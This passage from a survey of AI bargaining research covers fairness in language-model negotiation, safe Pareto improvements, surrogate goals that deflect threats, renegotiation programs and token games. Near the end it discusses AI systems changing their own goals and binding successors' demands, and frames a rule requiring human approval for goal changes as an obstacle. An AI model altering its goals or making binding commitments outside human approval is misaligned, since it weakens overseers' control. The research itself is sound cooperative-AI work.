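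Models also differ in how well they resolve conflicting preferences. *FAIRGAME* (2025) had models repeatedly play Bach or Stravinsky, which it calls by the older name Battle of the Sexes. By the last rounds, Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly, while Llama 3.1 405B still mostly failed to coordinate.

Two agents can avoid a clash by both falling back on equal shares, but this can waste resources when their needs differ. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), both agents requested the same amount of a shared resource in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds ended in an inefficient outcome. Agents may also abandon equal treatment when their interests differ too much. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents with slightly different valuations still acted alike but switched abruptly to selfish play once the difference was large.

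The 2021 taxonomy suggests that symmetric bargains should be easier to settle than asymmetric ones. *Sharing the Road* (2026), in which language-model agents bargain over road space for automated and human-driven vehicles, found the opposite pattern. The agents agreed in 6.67 per cent of trials when the two kinds of traffic were equally dense and in 35 per cent when they weren't. The lower figure implies only one agreement in 15 trials, and equal traffic doesn't guarantee symmetric payoffs. Still, a fair compromise does little to help two agents agree if each is trying to get more than half.

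*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) comes closer to testing an explicit standard. One agent followed an ethical framework, such as helping the worst-off patient first, and discussed how to allocate scarce hospital resources with a second agent that either had no assigned framework or favoured certain demographic groups. Over three rounds, the first agent partly moderated the second's bias, and their joint allocation could meet fairness criteria that neither agent's own allocation met. But the agents divided the resources among patients and kept nothing for themselves, so conceding did not reduce their own payoffs.

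Results for GPT-OSS-120B resemble the trade-off between reaching agreement and resisting exploitation. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) paired it with the recorded choices of students in a game where two players must divide disks on a board without talking. It did about as well as a simple cooperative rule that gives each disk to the nearest player. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025), the same model at low reasoning effort was so cooperative that agents trained to maximise their own rewards could exploit it.

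Piche and colleagues then trained agents with a method that accounts for how a partner's interests respond to the agent's behaviour. These agents cooperated with one another and punished greedy partners. But standards of fairness have little scope to conflict in their negotiation game. The items are worth the same in total to both players each round, and if the players ask for more than there is, the game divides the items in proportion to their requests. Incompatible demands therefore lead at worst to a poor division, whereas A and B would get no depot if their demands were incompatible.

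## Agreements that make conflict less damaging without changing demands

Two agents with clashing standards of fairness may never agree on how to divide something, but they may still agree that a fight over it should do less damage. Suppose firms A and B are dividing 10 units of profit from a joint invention. An agreement gives each firm 5 on average. If their demands are incompatible, they sue each other, which leaves each with −5. If this happens 20 per cent of the time, each firm expects

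0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−5) = 3.

Now suppose the firms agree in advance to cap their legal spending, so that a clash leaves each with −2. If they make the same demands as before, each expects 3.6. Both gain without accepting a smaller share.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed arrangements of this kind in 2022 and called them safe Pareto improvements. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained. To know whether an even split benefits A, we would have to know what A would have got without it, and A has a reason to exaggerate it. We don't need such an estimate for the cap, because both firms do better with it whether they would have clashed 1 per cent of the time or 90 per cent, provided that it doesn't change their demands.

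Keeping demands unchanged is essential. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes the idea as reducing the costs of conflict while committing to bargain as if those costs had not changed. CLR is the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research organisation that wants to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems.

### Surrogate goals

The earliest version of the idea is the surrogate goal, an extra goal given to an agent so that others will threaten it instead of something that matters. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the term a year later in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, where he called the extra goal a "honeypot".

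In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has an AI agent that makes decisions for him. To prepare for such threats, he can make the agent care about Alice burning $100 as much as he cares about her spending it on the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same to carry out and is just as likely to work, but Bob loses nothing if she carries it out.

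Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob 6 and earn Alice 6, while the adverts would cost Bob 10 and Alice 1. Bob's agent gives in to either threat 70 per cent of the time.

| Alice threatens to | Bob's average loss | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Run the adverts | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| Burn the money | 4.2 | 3.9 |

Alice has no reason to object to the surrogate goal, but she also has no reason to switch threats. Bob can give her a reason to switch by making his agent give in slightly more often when she threatens to burn money. If it gives in 71 per cent of the time, Alice gains 3.97 and Bob loses 4.26, which is still far less than 7.2. Bob could instead make his agent more resistant to threats about adverts. But if Alice then ignores the surrogate goal, the agent will respond to her in a way Bob might not have chosen.

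Alice also has to believe that the agent cares about the burned money, and the two threats have to cost her about the same. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) shows what happens if the surrogate threat is cheaper to carry out. Suppose a threat would cost the target *T* and the threatener *C*, and the two sides bargain over a payment *R* to call it off. If the threat is fully credible, the Nash solution maximises

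(*T* − *R*)(*C* + *R*), which gives *R* = (*T* − *C*)/2.

With *T* = 10 and *C* = 4, the target pays 3. If the surrogate threat costs the threatener only 2, the target pays 4, because the threatener now has a better no-deal payoff. The surrogate goal saves the target 10 if the talks fail and makes it pay 1 more if they succeed, so it is worth having only if the chance of failure is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is, so a designer may not know whether the chance of failure in a given case is above this threshold.

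Giving a language model a surrogate goal is also difficult, because the model may be less likely to give in to a threat it recognizes as harmless to its user. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore tried a method with three separate prompts. They first asked the model whether a message contained a surrogate threat. If it did, they had the model rewrite it as an ordinary threat. They then showed the model only the rewritten version and asked for a decision.

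The tests used 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would be equally burdensome for the threatener. The three-step method and fine-tuning (further training on examples) were about equally good at making the model respond the same way to both threats, and both did far better than just explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt. The three-step method had the fewest side effects, since it leaves the model's response unchanged whenever it detects no surrogate threat. The fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, and the models could only give in or refuse. The tests measured how a threatened agent responds, but not whether a threatener would trust it to respond that way.

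### Renegotiation programs

A surrogate goal protects one side from threats. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, consider arrangements that protect both sides. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before acting. A renegotiation program adds a second stage to an ordinary bargaining strategy:

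1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it follows its ordinary strategy.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both programs followed their ordinary strategies.
3. If the result would be wasteful, it compares the better outcome it would accept with the one the other program would accept.
4. If these match, it plays its part in the better outcome. If they don't, it follows its ordinary strategy.

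In one of the paper's examples, two AI assistants have to schedule a meeting. The first slot gives their users payoffs of (3, 1), the second gives (1, 3) and the third gives (1, 1). If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both users get 0. If each assistant insists on its own user's favourite slot, renegotiation lets them fall back on the third slot instead of failing to meet. Each assistant still makes its full demand, and the fallback applies only because the demands are incompatible. Countries could do something similar by committing to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

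DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player is willing to use a program that guarantees it at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. This is what the player would get by conceding everything to the other side. In the scheduling example, this payoff is 1, which a user gets by accepting the other's favourite slot. The players don't have to agree on what is fair or predict each other correctly.

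The proof works by taking any strategy a player might be considering and adding a willingness to fall back on the full-concession payoffs. The player loses nothing by this if the addition doesn't make the other side bargain harder. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, set out the assumptions in plainer terms:

- The players commit to their strategies independently of each other.
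- Every commitment is perfectly credible, for instance because each can read the other's code.
- The players know each other's payoffs and possible strategies, although Macé and colleagues expect that the result can be extended to cases where they don't.
- No player believes that the others will bargain more aggressively because it is willing to renegotiate.

For some beliefs that fit these assumptions, players have no reason to go beyond the guaranteed minimum. The guarantee rules out mutual annihilation if both players would rather yield to any demand than be destroyed, but it doesn't help a player who would rather fight than concede everything.

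### When milder conflict raises demands

In the example of the two firms, the cap raises each firm's average payoff from 3 to 3.6 if clashes still happen 20 per cent of the time. If their probability becomes *p*, each firm expects

5(1 − *p*) − 2*p* = 5 − 7*p*.

This exceeds 3 only if *p* is below 2/7, or about 29 per cent. If the cap makes clashes more common than that, both firms would be better off without it.

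This can easily happen. Suppose each firm can demand either a little or a lot:

| | B demands a little | B demands a lot |
|---|---|---|
| A demands a little | (5, 5) | (0.5, 9.5) |
| A demands a lot | (9.5, 0.5) | (−5, −5) |

In one equilibrium, each firm demands a lot 45 per cent of the time. They clash about 20 per cent of the time and receive an average payoff of about 3 each, as in the original example. If a cap raises the payoffs from a clash to −2, the prospect of a lawsuit deters high demands less, and in the corresponding equilibrium each firm demands a lot 64 per cent of the time. They then clash 41 per cent of the time, and the average payoff falls to about 2.1.

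The game also has equilibria in which one firm always gives way, so clashes never happen and the cap makes no difference. Real firms may not play any equilibrium, but whatever they expect of each other, a less damaging clash makes a high demand more attractive.

A fallback worth as much as full concession makes the problem worse. In this game, a firm that concedes gets 0.5, so the fallback replaces (−5, −5) with (0.5, 0.5). Demanding a lot is now never worse than demanding a little, and it earns 9.5 instead of 5 when the other firm demands a little. If both firms therefore always demand a lot, each gets the guaranteed 0.5, which is about 2.5 less than it averaged when incompatible demands led to a lawsuit.

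This doesn't contradict the proof by DiGiovanni and colleagues, which compares each strategy with a version of the same strategy that can renegotiate. A player may still start from a more aggressive strategy because it expects the other to renegotiate. In the 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. He also writes that one of the paper's programs needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

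The agenda discusses two conditions that might prevent higher demands. Participation independence requires A to make the demand it would have made if B had not joined the arrangement. B then can't lose by joining, since it faces the same demand either way and a clash does less damage. Foreknowledge independence requires A to make the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that B would not join.

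An agent can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Suppose A demands 60 per cent whether or not B joins, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known from the start that B would refuse. A has raised its demand because it expects clashes to be mild. If B then refuses to join, the two are more likely to clash, without the agreement to limit the damage. DiGiovanni says that researchers have not settled whether foreknowledge independence is necessary, or exactly what the argument for it is.

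With surrogate goals, the order of decisions may matter. If Bob gives his agent the surrogate goal and then lets it decide how to bargain, the agent has no reason to demand more, because it has as much to lose from burned money as Bob had from the adverts. If Bob instead sets the agent's demands before giving it the surrogate goal, he knows the goal will protect him, so he has less to fear from conflict and may demand more.

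### Better than the default is not always best

Even if demands stay the same, a safe Pareto improvement is only an improvement on what the parties would otherwise have done. Oesterheld has pointed out that this doesn't fully justify choosing the modified strategy, because a strategy that beats the original may not beat every other strategy the agent could have chosen.

Bob's surrogate goal reduces his average loss from 7.2 to 4.2. But if he could credibly commit his agent never to give in to threats, and Alice therefore made none, he would lose nothing. Compared with that alternative, the surrogate goal leaves Bob 4.2 worse off and Alice 3.9 better off, so it is costly help, even though it is free compared with his original strategy.

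Never giving in is also risky, because Bob loses 10 if Alice has already committed to running the adverts whenever he refuses. He may not know which alternative is available, and it is harder to call the surrogate goal a sacrifice if never giving in would probably have failed.

One way to narrow the gap is to show that an improvement is worth adding to any strategy, including a tough one. DiGiovanni and colleagues do this for renegotiation, although their result depends on what players believe about one another. Another way is for Bob to adopt the surrogate goal first and let the agent decide afterwards whether to resist threats. The surrogate goal then doesn't compete with a policy of resistance, because the agent can have both.

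### Commitments that others can check

Surrogate goals and renegotiation programs require each side to know how the other's agent makes decisions. This is difficult when the agents are AI systems and harder when they are people. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for commitments that an observer can check afterwards from the players' actions, so that courts or reputation can enforce them.

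In their main example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can claim the disputed part by diplomatic announcement or by sending its navy:

| | B announces | B sends its navy |
|---|---|---|
| A announces | (2, 2) | (0, 5) |
| A sends its navy | (5, 0) | (−10, −10) |

Each country can also claim the whole seaway, including the part inside the other's territory. This leaves the claiming country worse off whatever the other does, so by default neither would do it. But if they agreed that both would claim the whole seaway, one by navy and the other by announcement, the payoffs would be 8 and −1. The total of 7 is higher than any total in the table.

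The countries can use this outcome without agreeing on who should get the 8. Each secretly writes "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper. They reveal the papers together, and a public lottery then decides what they actually do. They agree on the odds in advance so that each pair of papers has these average payoffs:

| | B writes "announce" | B writes "navy" |
|---|---|---|
| A writes "announce" | (3.2, 3.2) | (2, 5) |
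| A writes "navy" | (5, 2) | (−4, −4) |

If A writes "navy" and B writes "announce", for example, A has a two-thirds chance of getting 8 and a one-third chance of getting −1, which averages 5. Each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one, plus 2. (The paper prints −5.5 for the last outcome, which doesn't fit this formula. A coin toss between two announcements and a naval clash gives −4.)

Sauerberg and Oesterheld call this a token game. Because the new payoffs only rescale the old ones, the countries face the same strategic choice as before. If they play it the same way, neither does worse in any case and both usually do better. The cap on legal costs changed only the payoffs from a clash, which made high demands more attractive. The token game also raises the payoff from giving way, so high demands become no more attractive relative to giving way.

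This assumes that players would treat the two games alike, which is doubtful for language models. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, models' cooperation rates changed a good deal when the researchers multiplied the payoffs and changed nothing else. An agent that responds to the size of the numbers might choose "navy" more often in one game than in the other.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add the ability to destroy money, pay each other and trade with outsiders. Trading with outsiders can solve the firms' problem. Suppose A and B write down their demands instead of acting on them. Whatever they write, they split the 10 units evenly and then make payments that leave each with the payoff in the original table. If both demanded a lot, each has to go from 5 to −5, so together they pay out 20.

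Before writing down their demands, the firms sell an outside bettor the right to receive the money they would lose in a clash. If the bettor expects a clash about 20 per cent of the time, the right is worth about 4, so each firm gets 2 in advance. A clash still costs each firm as much as before, so neither has a new reason to raise its demand. But the money goes to the bettor instead of being spent on a lawsuit. Each firm averages 3 from the game and 2 from the sale, for a total of 5, the same as if they never clashed.

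The arrangement is safe only for the firms, since the bettor takes an ordinary gamble and may lose money. The firms must not make other commitments before the sale, because they could raise the price by promising to be aggressive. The bettor must have no influence over the firms' demands, and the firms should learn the price only after revealing those demands. The full gain of 2 requires the bettor to pay what the right is worth on average, but even a smaller payment would leave both firms better off.

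### Choosing among several improvements

There is often more than one safe Pareto improvement, and the parties may prefer different ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. Suppose two countries are about to fight over territory worth 10. A would win with a probability of 70 per cent, and the war would cost each side 3. They could hold a lottery instead:

| | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
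|---|---|---|
| War | 4 | 0 |
| Lottery that gives A a 70 per cent chance | 7 | 3 |
| Lottery that gives each a 50 per cent chance | 5 | 5 |

Both countries prefer either lottery to war. But if A accepts only the first and B only the second, they go to war anyway. They now disagree about the odds instead of the territory. Less is at stake, since each country gains at least 1 from the lottery it likes less, but neither is sure to give way.

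For B, accepting the first lottery is free help if A would otherwise have fought, but it leaves B worse off by 2 if A was about to accept the second. The concession guarantee doesn't help here, because a country that conceded the whole territory would get 0, and neither country expects less than 0 from war.

In their 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how often improvements exist and how hard it is to choose among them. They generated 50,000 random two-player games at each of seven sizes, from three to nine actions per player. Token games with payments made improvements much more common, and larger, than earlier methods did. But payments also tended to make the choice among improvements harder, because players can use them to shift gains from one to the other. Giving agents altered goals, as in Oesterheld and Conitzer's original proposal, tended to leave players with easier choices.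 Because the payoffs were random, the results can't show how often real disputes allow such improvements.

### Whether AI systems would use them

If these arrangements benefit everyone, one might expect sufficiently capable AI systems to adopt them without help. DiGiovanni thinks they probably will, but sees a risk that AI systems or their developers will rule the arrangements out first. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval. The AI could not then adopt a surrogate goal if a conflict had left nobody to approve it.

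Hasty commitments carry a similar risk. Two AI systems might each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource before either can see that the other has done the same. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes this kind of situation in two phases. In the first, agents can restrict how they will later bargain, open or close channels of information about each other's commitments, or take time to prepare. In the second, they know each other's full strategies and state their demands, then either agree or carry out their plans for disagreement. The model assumes that all commitments are credible and that neither side has private information. It doesn't assume that agents commit simultaneously, can read each other's code or reach an equilibrium.

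The renegotiation proof assumes that agents commit simultaneously, so it doesn't apply directly to agents that act in this order. DiGiovanni says that unpublished work suggests the core argument doesn't need this assumption, but that this still needs careful checking. If moving second weakens an agent's incentive to accept an improvement, a developer that waits too long could lose the opportunity.

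The agenda plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, misunderstand the concept or make clear mistakes in reasoning about it. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives guidance on building such tests. So far the evidence is anecdotal. DiGiovanni reports that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about these ideas, even with substantial background material. He expects clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how much they will reveal about later systems.

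A model that reasons poorly about the theory may still be able to carry out an arrangement that someone else designed. In the three-step method, the model only has to recognise a surrogate threat, rewrite it and respond as usual. Deciding whether to adopt a surrogate goal, and on what terms, is harder because the agent has to judge how the other side will respond.
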